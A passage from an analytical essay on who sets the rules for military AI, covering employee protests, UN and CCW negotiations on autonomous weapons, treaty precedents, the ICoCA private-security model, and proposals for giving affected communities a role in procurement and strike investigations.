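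Later protests have had mixed results. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, and the contract continued. At Microsoft, employees campaigned for more than a year against the company's work for the Israeli military, and some lost their jobs. Press reports prompted Microsoft to cut off the Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025, but the employees' campaign had probably made those reports harder for the company to ignore.

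The two largest employee protests of 2026 had different results. OpenAI's employees helped win stricter surveillance terms, though the company kept its Pentagon contract. Employees of Google and OpenAI also supported Anthropic in court, but Google signed its own classified agreement in April.

Employees have less bargaining power than they had in 2018. Google was then the Pentagon's main partner on Maven, but eight companies can now put AI on the classified networks. If the staff of one refuse, the Pentagon can turn to another within months. A refusal would be far more effective if workers at several suppliers acted together. NSPM-11 also makes it riskier for a company to accept its employees' limits, because the company may lose its government contracts.

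American voters can pressure Congress, and American companies can go to court. People in Gaza or Iran have little hope of succeeding at either, so engineers in California who take up their cause may be the closest thing they have to representatives. Some of these engineers have relatives there, and several have given up their jobs. But the people they speak for didn't choose them and can't instruct them.

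## What can other states achieve through international talks?

Governments can commit their armies to rules by signing treaties with one another. Protests by engineers can't do this, though they can make a military lose a supplier for a while. Most governments build no frontier models, so international talks are their best chance to influence rules that suppliers and defence departments otherwise settle without them. The most important talks take place in four forums.

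| Forum | Who has a voice | How it decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 member states | Consensus | Protocols that bind the states accepting them |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members, with one vote each | Majority vote | Recommendations, or a decision to start treaty talks |
| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | States except Russia, plus companies, researchers and campaigners | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Voluntary principles |
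| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI | States that endorse a text launched by the United States | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Voluntary principles |

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. In 2016 its members set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains that any state or campaign group can attend its meetings, but only members can make decisions. Iran has never joined the CCW, so it would have no vote on a rule about weapons that its enemies might use against it.

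No state has a veto in the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by vote within a week. But a treaty adopted this way binds only the states that join it.

The Netherlands started the REAIM summits in 2023, partly to bring companies into the discussion. About 60 countries endorsed the outcome document at each of the first two summits. Only 35 did so at the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The documents are unenforceable and mostly contain common-sense commitments, such as using AI in ways that comply with humanitarian law. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, suggest that governments unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to sign even such statements if the great powers might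 object. They still want middle powers to run the summits, and Kenya has offered to host the next one in April 2027.

The Political Declaration shows the risk of relying on one powerful sponsor. The Biden administration launched it in 2023 and more than 50 states endorsed it. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the process held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, then stopped when the American administration changed in 2025.

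### Autonomous weapons are only part of the subject

The CCW group deals with autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems. A strict treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the strike on the school in Minab or Israel's use of Lavender, because people reportedly approved the targets in both cases. It could give militaries a reason to keep a person in the process for appearance's sake, since an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds may be enough to take the system outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

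UN members held their first talks on military AI as a whole over three days in Geneva in June 2026. The United States did not attend. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) reports that Israel and most of the large technology companies in the military AI business took no active part. So the talks on decision-support systems went ahead largely without the governments and suppliers best known for using and selling them.

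Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants agreed on little beyond the need for further talks, and South Korea's ambassador asked states to consider next steps before the General Assembly's autumn session.

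Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* makes one of the stricter proposals, that states stop using AI for the use of force, including in decision-support systems, until international rules and safeguards exist. This would cover Maven, and the Pentagon seems very unlikely to accept that during a war.

Joris and colleagues, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, argue that states can build on principles they have already accepted for AI in general, such as transparency and oversight. They cite the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and a 2024 General Assembly resolution. But the EU act excludes military uses, the convention excludes national defence, and the resolution covers only non-military AI. Governments accepted those principles partly because their armies would not have to follow them.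 The stronger part of the argument, which the Geneva discussion hardly touched on, is that human rights law already applies in wartime, so a state that collects people's phone records to build a target list needs a legal basis for doing so.

Outsiders didn't all want the same thing in June. India's ambassador said that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported, but also asked for fair access to AI for developing countries. A government that expects to fight with this technology may worry more about lacking access to it than about having no say in the rules.

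According to Just Security, most states at the meeting wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every member. China supported the idea and used the American absence to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies. Russia said it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, which the United States had prevented from meeting formally that year.

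The United States still has some involvement in international work on military AI. The UN's disarmament research institute opened a centre on AI and security in 2026, and its director said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October the institute announced a forum on military AI and voluntary guidelines for companies. The five powers may have been willing to fund the centre partly because a research centre can't commit any state to anything.

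### What the General Assembly's votes show

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, each time first in its disarmament committee and then in full session. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The other 30 UN members voted against, abstained or did not vote. Earlier votes on this and related subjects had similar results, with one exception.

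| Subject and stage | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons, full Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI in general, committee, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command systems, committee, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

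These majorities are large partly because the resolutions ask for little. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* only called on CCW members to work towards completing their draft "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution on military AI arranged the three days of talks in Geneva. The United States had supported an earlier version but objected even to this one, saying it risked "creating a global governance regime" over the technology and American soldiers.

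No state with nuclear weapons supported the nuclear resolution that Mexico introduced, but these states don't necessarily reject the principle behind it. China refused to endorse the 2024 REAIM document mainly because of its wording on keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions. Yet two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed between themselves that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

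Some of the hesitation comes from states that fear an invasion. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania among the countries that abstained that year. A government that might have to hold off a larger army has good reason to be careful about giving up a weapon that could make up for a shortage of soldiers.

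### The CCW conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had been growing before the Geneva talks. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, and a year later over 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In early September 2026 the group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards treaty talks. Critics thought the United States and Russia had already weakened the text badly.

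The CCW's review conference opened on November 16. Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates spent the week in informal session. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said this deprived the conference of its mandate to review the convention (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

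Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that CCW members negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. If all 98 are CCW members, that is about three-quarters of the membership. The campaign wants a treaty, and "open to" is a generous category, but nobody seems to dispute that the proposal had a clear majority.

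*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes to the text. Løvold works for the advocacy group Lex International.

| Time | What the text would have members do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
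| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. By 2:00 on Saturday the text no longer committed anyone to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said Russia's chief negotiator claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, so it could let Russia hold out for a result that suited both countries.

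The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument. Members will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, and any one of them will be able to block that decision. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. "Diplomats are very slow," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

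The loss of the word "negotiate" probably matters less than the argument about it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted the finished treaty. But that mandate specified a convention and the committee could take decisions by vote, whereas the CCW's mandate specifies neither a convention nor voting. The CCW's mandate does go slightly further than its previous one, which asked the experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument", because members have now agreed, after 13 years of discussion, to draft the instrument itself.

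### What consensus does

A simple calculation shows why agreement among so many states is hard. Suppose each of the CCW's 128 members has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

So a text that each member is 99 percent likely to accept would still fail almost three times out of four, while under majority voting it would practically always pass.

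The model is crude, most obviously because it treats all members as equally likely to object. Panama co-sponsored the proposal, while Russia opposed it from the start. Suppose instead that 126 members are certain to agree and the other two each have a 50 percent chance of objecting. The text then passes 25 percent of the time, close to the first result, but the remedy is different. Leaving out the two possible objectors would raise the chance of success to 100 percent, whereas leaving out any two members in the first version would raise it only from 27.6 to 28.2 percent. The events of November look much more like the second version, so winning over a few more supporters would hardly have helped.

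Members also influence each other's decisions. Allies often take the same position, and a government with doubts can stay quiet while one that is less embarrassed to object blocks agreement. So nobody can be sure how many others would have objected if Russia had given way.

In the model, the text is also fixed. In practice, supporters can keep weakening a text until the last objector accepts it, as they did on Friday night. Consensus therefore tends to produce weak agreements rather than open failures, and a government can describe a weak agreement as progress.

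Requiring everyone's consent can restrain a rash attack, but in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) it has nearly the opposite effect. Any member can block a restriction on a weapon, and members can build or use the weapon without the others' agreement.

There is still a case for requiring consensus, because a rule is worth more if the main military powers accept it, and they are more likely to take part if they can't be outvoted. In 1995 CCW members banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban, and militaries have largely kept to it. But those governments gave up little, because blinding lasers were never central to how they fought.

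### Does existing law already cover autonomous weapons?

Russia argued at the conference that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons, and the United States has long taken a similar view. A commander who releases a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers is already breaking the law. A new treaty might add nothing to that rule, and it might outlaw a system that later proves better at sparing civilians than a frightened young soldier.

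This is a good answer to anyone who thinks autonomous weapons operate outside the law, but a less convincing reason to write no further rules. Existing law doesn't specify how much control a person must have over a weapon, how well a military must test it, or whether a machine may select people as targets. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. If such a weapon were accurate enough, it could be lawful today but illegal under a treaty with that prohibition. The two sides therefore disagree about what the law should be as well as what it already requires.

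The American position is also weak because the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clauses rely on the law to set limits that suppliers' restrictions used to set. This gives the United States less reason than most governments to object to making the law more precise.

### A treaty made outside the CCW

States have twice given up on the CCW and made a treaty elsewhere. In 1996 its members agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban instead, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway began similar talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after CCW members failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate a treaty on them. Those talks produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008.

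Both treaties had substantial effects. About 160 states belong to the mine treaty, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 110 states belong to the cluster munitions treaty, and by the end of 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, almost 1.5 million munitions. The Landmine Monitor, an annual count by campaigners, recorded over 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The mine treaty was not the only cause of this fall, because some wars ended in those years and mine clearance had begun before the treaty.

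The treaties also affected some states that never joined. The United States stayed out of the ban on anti-personnel mines but has hardly used them since 1991. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them, saying that the political climate had made foreign sales difficult. Similar pressure may influence AI suppliers, since they too sell to many governments and care about their reputation.

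But neither treaty stopped the states that most wanted these weapons. Russia, China and the United States did not join either one. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and both sides have fired cluster munitions there. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. The Landmine Monitor's casualty count for 2024 was again above 6,000.

The war has also weakened the mine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn since late 2025 because they did not want to face Russia without a weapon that Russia uses freely. Four of the five had abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons. The withdrawals are the best evidence for the opponents' other claim, that rules without the main military powers have little effect. Such rules can have a large effect in peacetime but then lose members when a non-member becomes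 a threat.

Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to ban than mines. Many armies had decided that they could manage without mines, whereas Pete Hegseth has called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Most of those drones still have pilots, and campaigners told the Associated Press that armed drones that choose their own targets are not yet widely used. There may therefore still be time for a ban like the one on blinding lasers, although demand for autonomous weapons is much greater than it was for those lasers. Compliance would also be harder to check than it is for mines, which inspectors can count, because a software update could turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one.

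A treaty could be useful even without the United States and Russia, because its members could refuse to buy or host prohibited systems and bar their own companies from supplying parts. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) argues that middle powers have an opening to bridge the divide over military AI, because the United States can't build the technology alone. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory. Both governments sponsor the UN talks on military AI. But withholding chips or machines to change American weapons policy would invite severe retaliation, and both countries rely on the United States for their defence. They are more likely to use their position to be heard in negotiations than to force a change in policy.

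Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now leave the CCW. Rauf expects them to wait for what the experts produce by 2028. The two-year mandate makes leaving awkward, because any government that doesn't want a treaty can say talks are already under way.

Before the Spanish summit, Just Security predicted that states which moved the talks on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly would be unlikely to agree to a second formal process on the rest of military AI. Diplomats from small countries already struggle to follow the UN's working groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons. Supporters may have to choose between a treaty on autonomous weapons, which is more developed and has more support, and talks on decision-support systems, which would cover the software that armies already use every day to choose targets.

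## How could affected people take part in setting the rules?

A family from Minab could in theory attend UN talks on military AI with a campaign group, but only governments would decide. Several designs would give affected people a larger role. One has operated for more than a decade in private security, where governments also pay companies for work that can get foreigners killed.

### The private security precedent

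In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad, while protecting US diplomats. Iraq could not prosecute them, because an order left over from the occupation gave foreign contractors immunity. Switzerland and the ICRC had already started talks about such companies, and 17 states adopted the resulting Montreux Document in 2008.

According to the Swiss foreign ministry, *The Montreux Document* sets out what international law already requires of the state that hires a private military or security company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. It creates no new obligations, and 61 states now support it. Dividing responsibility this way gives three governments a reason to watch the same company. With military AI there are often only two. The United States, for example, is both Palantir's home and its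 main military customer.

States have not always supervised private security companies closely. *The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct*, from DCAF, a Geneva centre on security governance, cites a study which found that national licensing systems were often underfunded and had low standards. A separate code for the companies followed in 2010, and the Stimson Center's *Private Actors, State Responsibility* notes that companies and civil society had a larger part in writing it. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) has overseen the code since 2013.

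According to ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), the association had 8 governments, 177 companies and 60 civil society groups from 25 countries. Each of these three parts elects four of the twelve directors. Under ICoCA's *The Articles of Association*, a board decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each part, so three directors from the same part can block it.

Wallace (2017), a legal critique of the association, worried that companies could dominate the election of directors because they far outnumber the other members. The current articles prevent this by letting each group of members elect only its own directors. This is a good defence against capture by industry, though it gives industry a veto too. It also depends on people taking part. ICoCA's *Q4 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that one of the four government seats was empty in late 2025. Two government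 directors could therefore have blocked any decision.

People who live near the guards have no separate representation. More member companies operate in Iraq than in any other country, but Iraq's government is not a member. Iraqis have to rely on civil society groups to speak for them.

### What happens to a complaint

Anyone can complain if a member company has harmed them, or if they think one has broken the code or is about to. ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* says that staff speak English, French, Spanish, Italian and German and may ask a member group to help with other languages, which would include the Arabic or Kurdish that most Iraqis speak.

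The association first refers a complainant to the company's own grievance procedure. If the complainant says that procedure is unfair or useless, the association can review it, recommend changes and suggest mediation. It can't award compensation, and its strongest sanction is to expel the company. Wallace objected that victims want redress, not a debate about the merits of a grievance procedure. Wallace also objected that both sides had to promise confidentiality.

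ICoCA counts 57 complaints since it began operating, although its own pages give slightly different totals. Only 19 alleged a breach of the code, and 14 of those came in 2025. That is very few for companies working in 106 countries and territories. The more likely reason seems to be that most people the guards might harm have never heard of the association or see little point in writing to it, though perhaps most of the guards behave well.

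Expulsions follow a similar pattern. The association ended the membership or affiliation of 12 companies in 2021 (*Member Monitoring 2021 Summary*, 2022), five in 2022 (*Member Monitoring 2022 Summary*, 2023) and one in 2025. Only three of those 18 companies lost their place for failing to cooperate in good faith, and three others had not sent in their annual self-assessment. The published figures give no reason for the other 12.

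The association carried out its first field review in December 2024, at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, after UN experts alleged abuses there. ICoCA's *Due Diligence for Responsible Security in Tanzania* (2025) acknowledges that the mine's operator, Barrick, hosted the visit and is a non-voting observer of the association. The reviewers met guards, managers, police and residents, and found no evidence that the security company had broken the code.

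But the review did not cover the police who also guard the mine. Two months earlier, Coumans (2024) had collected accounts from local people who said those police had attacked them, in *Reported Violence against Indigenous Kuria by Mine Police*. The review could therefore clear the company without answering the complaint that mattered most to local people. Tanzanian families have also gone to court in Canada, where Ontario's appeal court ruled against them in April 2026, according to RAID's *Tanzanians seeking justice for Barrick mine violence* (2026).

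An association for AI suppliers would have the same weakness. It could ask Palantir whether its software warned officers about old records, but it could question the officers about why they ignored a warning only if their ministry had agreed to answer.

### Could AI suppliers have something similar?

Security companies join ICoCA largely because their customers require it. A defence ministry could likewise require its AI suppliers to join a similar body, but the Pentagon is moving the other way, under a presidential memorandum that tells agencies to drop suppliers who want to restrict how the government uses their products. The United States has a seat on ICoCA's board, so it already accepts a kind of shared oversight for armed guards that it has not accepted for AI.

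The nearest equivalent for military AI is a set of guidelines for suppliers, which the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is still drafting with the UN human rights office. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* names Microsoft and Hitachi America among the contributors and says that others have chosen not to be listed. The guidelines will be voluntary, and contributing to them creates no commitments. Capture is also hard to guard against when outsiders can't see who is helping to write the rules.

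The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) might extend its code to some technology companies. A student group that worked with ICoCA recommended treating these companies as security providers if they test warfare technology in conflict areas while aiding one side. They would then be subject to ICoCA's existing complaints process, though it is not very strong.

Rivals may refuse to take part. The United States and China were among the original backers of the Montreux Document, as the Swiss foreign ministry's list of *Participating States of the Montreux Document* shows. They probably backed it because it required nothing new of them. Russia never joined, and its Wagner Group fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries outside the system. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems* came out of two years of talks among Chinese,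 American and other experts, but these were academics and former officials who could not commit their governments.

This is a serious objection to any rule that puts an army at a disadvantage, but a weak one to many of the checks that would protect civilians. For example, an army that confirms a building is still a barracks before attacking it wastes fewer missiles, whatever its enemy does.

### Asking companies to look for harm

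Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), every company should carry out human-rights due diligence. This means looking for harm its business might do, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it. The company should also consult people who may be affected.

A company's responsibility depends on its connection to the harm. It must avoid causing or contributing to abuses. Shift's *Pillar 2*, an annotated version of the text, adds that a company should try to prevent harm directly linked to its products through a customer, even if the company did not contribute to that harm. A supplier that knowingly sold a targeting model with a high false-alarm rate would probably have contributed to a wrongful strike, while one that only stored the target list might be linked to the strike.

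The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* applies the principles to cloud services and other software with military uses. It found that arms companies still largely fail to examine what customers do with their products, and that many treat a government's approval of a sale as a substitute for doing so. When human rights groups challenged such approvals in the Netherlands and Spain, courts turned them away on the ground that an arms export licence did not directly affect them. That leaves the challenge to victims, who may be in a war zone.

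A supplier often can't see what its customer is doing, especially on a classified network. The Global Network Initiative's *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) therefore advises companies to examine a government's record before signing a contract. Civil society experts want companies to keep the right to end the contract if the government violates it or breaks international law. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up much of that freedom in Project Nimbus, so due diligence that started after signing would have come too late.

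The same article notes that a company can more easily investigate an allegation that names a product, a customer and a harm. Microsoft acted on such an allegation about the Israeli intelligence unit, but it came from journalists. The Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded could hardly have known enough to make it themselves.

Companies can also decide whether to answer campaigners. Amnesty International reports in *Global* (2026) that it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on May 5 about the human-rights risks of military use. OpenAI replied within a week, while Anthropic had not replied by the time Amnesty published. In *When algorithms go to war*, the Dutch peace group PAX calls on investors to demand guarantees from the companies they finance. Investors are harder to ignore than campaigners, but they were not chosen by the people under bombardment.

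### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to resemble the population. They hear from experts, discuss a subject over several meetings and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly had 99 ordinary members when it recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017. Parliament then took up the subject, and a year later 66 percent of voters approved a change to the constitution.

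Choosing an assembly's members by lottery makes it hard for an organised group to fill it with supporters, although whoever picks the experts and writes the questions still has a lot of influence. Secrecy needn't prevent an assembly from discussing how many civilians a system should be allowed to wrongly flag for each extra fighter it finds, because members don't have to see a target list to do so.

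A national citizens' assembly would leave out the foreigners most at risk, but an assembly can also be international. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change, and local groups recruited them. Recruiting this way would be nearly impossible in a city under attack, and dangerous for anyone seen to cooperate. Governments were also free to ignore the Global Assembly's results.

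Organisers could turn to exiles, but exile groups may have their own aims. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Iraqi National Congress introduced American officials and journalists to defectors whose claims about Iraqi weapons proved false. Including people from places where the bombing has stopped would be safer. Residents of Mosul, which American-led forces bombed heavily in 2016 and 2017, could explain what a targeting system might misread about a crowded street, though they could not speak for Iranians.

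### Public input into a model's rules

In a 2023 experiment by Anthropic, about 1,000 Americans used an online tool to write short statements and vote on each other's. They produced 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers kept the statements with broad support, merged duplicates and turned them into principles for training a model. Abiri notes that the public's principles put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than Anthropic's own.

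In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to compare model answers, and it changed some passages of its published rules as a result. Like Anthropic, it kept the final decision for itself. Even a binding vote on Anthropic's constitution might change nothing for an officer using Claude, because the company's military models do not have to follow it.

Participation can also start too late for people to oppose having a tool at all. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines a tool that scores families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for the risk of child maltreatment. The county spent four years on it, with an ethics review and two evaluations. But by the time participation began, the process had already filtered out objections to having such a tool, and the official documents treat families as sources of data. A defence ministry would repeat the mistake if it consulted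 people only about which model to buy.

People also need to find out what happened to their contribution. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that records who took part and what influence they had, even if the supplier later changes. The ledger would make it harder for a ministry to claim support it never had, though it couldn't force the ministry to listen.

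### A veto for affected communities

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want communities exposed to military AI to be able to block projects, not just comment on them. Most of their examples concern research. A university, for instance, might need a committee's approval before it accepted military money or transferred a model. Specified conditions, such as a credible risk of breaking international law, would trigger the veto, which could be appealed.

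They support the idea with a simple model. If *n* organisations share responsibility for a project and each coordinates with probability *a*, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

aⁿ⁻¹ / n

With their default values of six organisations and 0.95, this comes to 0.95⁵ / 6, or about 13 percent. With a veto, they set it at 100 percent. The 13 percent illustrates how responsibility gets lost in a long chain, but the 100 percent is an assumption, so the model can't show that a veto would work.

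The cited precedents differ in their power to enforce rules. Ethics boards for medical research can stop a study. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect and report, but it can't stop a determined government. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

A ministry could also easily avoid a veto over research by taking the work to a company that had no such committee. A veto over operations would be worse, because a hostile group might capture it. Sahoo and colleagues recognise this risk, and appeals would reduce it only if the appeal body were harder to capture.

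*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) offers a more workable proposal, though it was not written for armies. It would give paid community bodies authority over what developers test and what results a system must achieve before anyone deploys it. Contracts or regulation would set out these powers. Such a body could refuse to approve a system that confuses schools with barracks, but it would have no say over whether to attack a particular barracks.

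### Investigating strikes

Survivors often know things that a military doesn't, such as who was in a building. In June 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch public learned only in 2019, from journalists, that their country was responsible. An independent commission reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on American intelligence. By then the Dutch government had paid for rebuilding projects in the town, but had not compensated individuals for their losses.

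The commission established a good deal, but it did so almost ten years late. A targeting model may go through dozens of versions in that time, so an investigation has to start early enough to preserve both the rubble and the software's records.

Britain's inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by its special forces in Afghanistan shows one way to handle secret evidence. A judge hears classified evidence in closed sessions, while bereaved families take part in the open ones through their lawyers. Having to trust the judge about evidence they can't see is a real loss for the families, but they are better off than Barakat, whose claim the American military reviewed by itself.

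### Promises that outsiders could enforce

A contract can give rights to someone who didn't sign it. The EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad let people enforce many of the promises that the companies sending and receiving their data make to each other. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, clothing brands signed a safety agreement with trade unions that allowed binding arbitration. In 2018 one brand settled a case under the agreement for $2.3 million, most of it for repairing factories.

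American courts rarely assume that a government contract gives outsiders the right to enforce it. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let a California county sue drug companies over prices they had agreed with the government. An AI contract would have to grant this right explicitly, and a ministry would have to agree to include it.

A defence ministry might be more willing to accept a clause that restricts the supplier than one that restricts the ministry itself. The supplier could promise to keep a record of every recommendation and to report known faults within days. If it broke that promise, an organisation named in the contract could take it to arbitration before an arbitrator with a security clearance. This would leave the ministry free to choose its targets and give outsiders some influence over the tools it uses.

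### Five tests

The table judges each design as it exists or as its supporters propose it.

| Design | Who is represented | What they may know | Can they change a decision? | Redress | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association like ICoCA | States, companies and civil society groups | Mostly what companies report, in confidence | Yes, over the code and membership | Mediation or expulsion, no award | Only if ministries cooperate |
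| Company due diligence | Whoever the company consults | What it chooses to share | Only if the company agrees | Varies by company | Poorly, since suppliers may not see the use |
| Citizens' assembly | A sample, usually of one country | Public evidence | Indirectly, through government | None | Well for general rules |
| Public input into model rules | Whoever the developer invites | The draft rules | Only if the developer agrees | None | Poorly, since military models may differ |
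| Community veto | Affected groups, if someone can identify them | As much as the veto body sees | Yes | Prevention, no compensation | Only with cleared members |
| Independent strike investigation | Survivors and witnesses | Findings, with some parts withheld | Future decisions only | A finding, sometimes payment | Well, with closed hearings |
| Enforceable clause | The people or groups it names | The clause, and evidence in a dispute | Yes, within its terms | Repair or payment | Fairly well, with a cleared arbitrator |

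None of the designs in the table does well on all five tests. Those that best represent people in a war zone mostly take effect after the harm has happened, and those that take effect earlier tend to represent other people. A ministry would need at least three of the designs.

### One purchase, from tender to strike

Suppose a European ministry has software that recommends targets, and it wants to add a frontier model that reads intelligence reports and explains why a site might be military. The ministry expects to use the system abroad, alongside a larger ally.

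*Before the contract*, the ministry publishes what it wants the model to do and asks whether the model should do this at all. A citizens' assembly considers the general limits, such as whether the model may recommend individual people as targets or only objects. A panel of twelve then turns the answers into tests. Four members come from the ministry, four from groups that work in likely war zones and four from independent technical institutes. The panel uses ICoCA's voting rule, so no group can approve the tests alone.

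Human Rights Watch warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has in practice become the testing ground. The panel therefore sees the test results before anyone signs. Two members from outside the ministry, who have security clearance, examine the full data, and the rest get a summary. The public can read the rules, such as the one that no building may stay on a target list without a recent image, but the pictures that fool the model stay secret.

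Delay is the strongest objection at this stage. If the panel takes four months to review a model and the supplier releases a new one every month, the panel will never catch up. It should therefore approve the tests instead of each model. A new version would take the same hidden tests, perhaps within days, and return to the panel only if it failed or gained a new function. In an emergency, the minister could approve the system for 60 days without the panel, but would have to give parliament written reasons.

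*During use*, civilians aren't asked to approve attacks, but hospitals, schools and aid groups can register their locations and report mistakes, in local languages and through an organisation they trust. A report makes an officer check the target again but doesn't remove it automatically, because an enemy could register a barracks as a school. Some groups will understandably refuse to share their location. In April 2024 Israeli strikes killed seven aid workers in Gaza whose organisation had coordinated its movements with the military.

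An inspector with security clearance checks how often officers reject the model's recommendations and how long they spend on each. If officers start approving each recommendation within 20 seconds, the inspector can suspend the model until the ministry explains why, and officers can still choose targets without it.

*After a strike*, survivors can file a claim without proving that software was involved. An independent investigator collects the records, and a lawyer with security clearance examines the secret ones on the survivors' behalf. The survivors learn whether the military meant to hit the building, whether the system had recommended the strike and what went wrong. They can appeal if they are refused payment. If the supplier failed to keep the records it promised, the organisation named in the contract can begin arbitration.

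| Stage | Who is heard | What they can do | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
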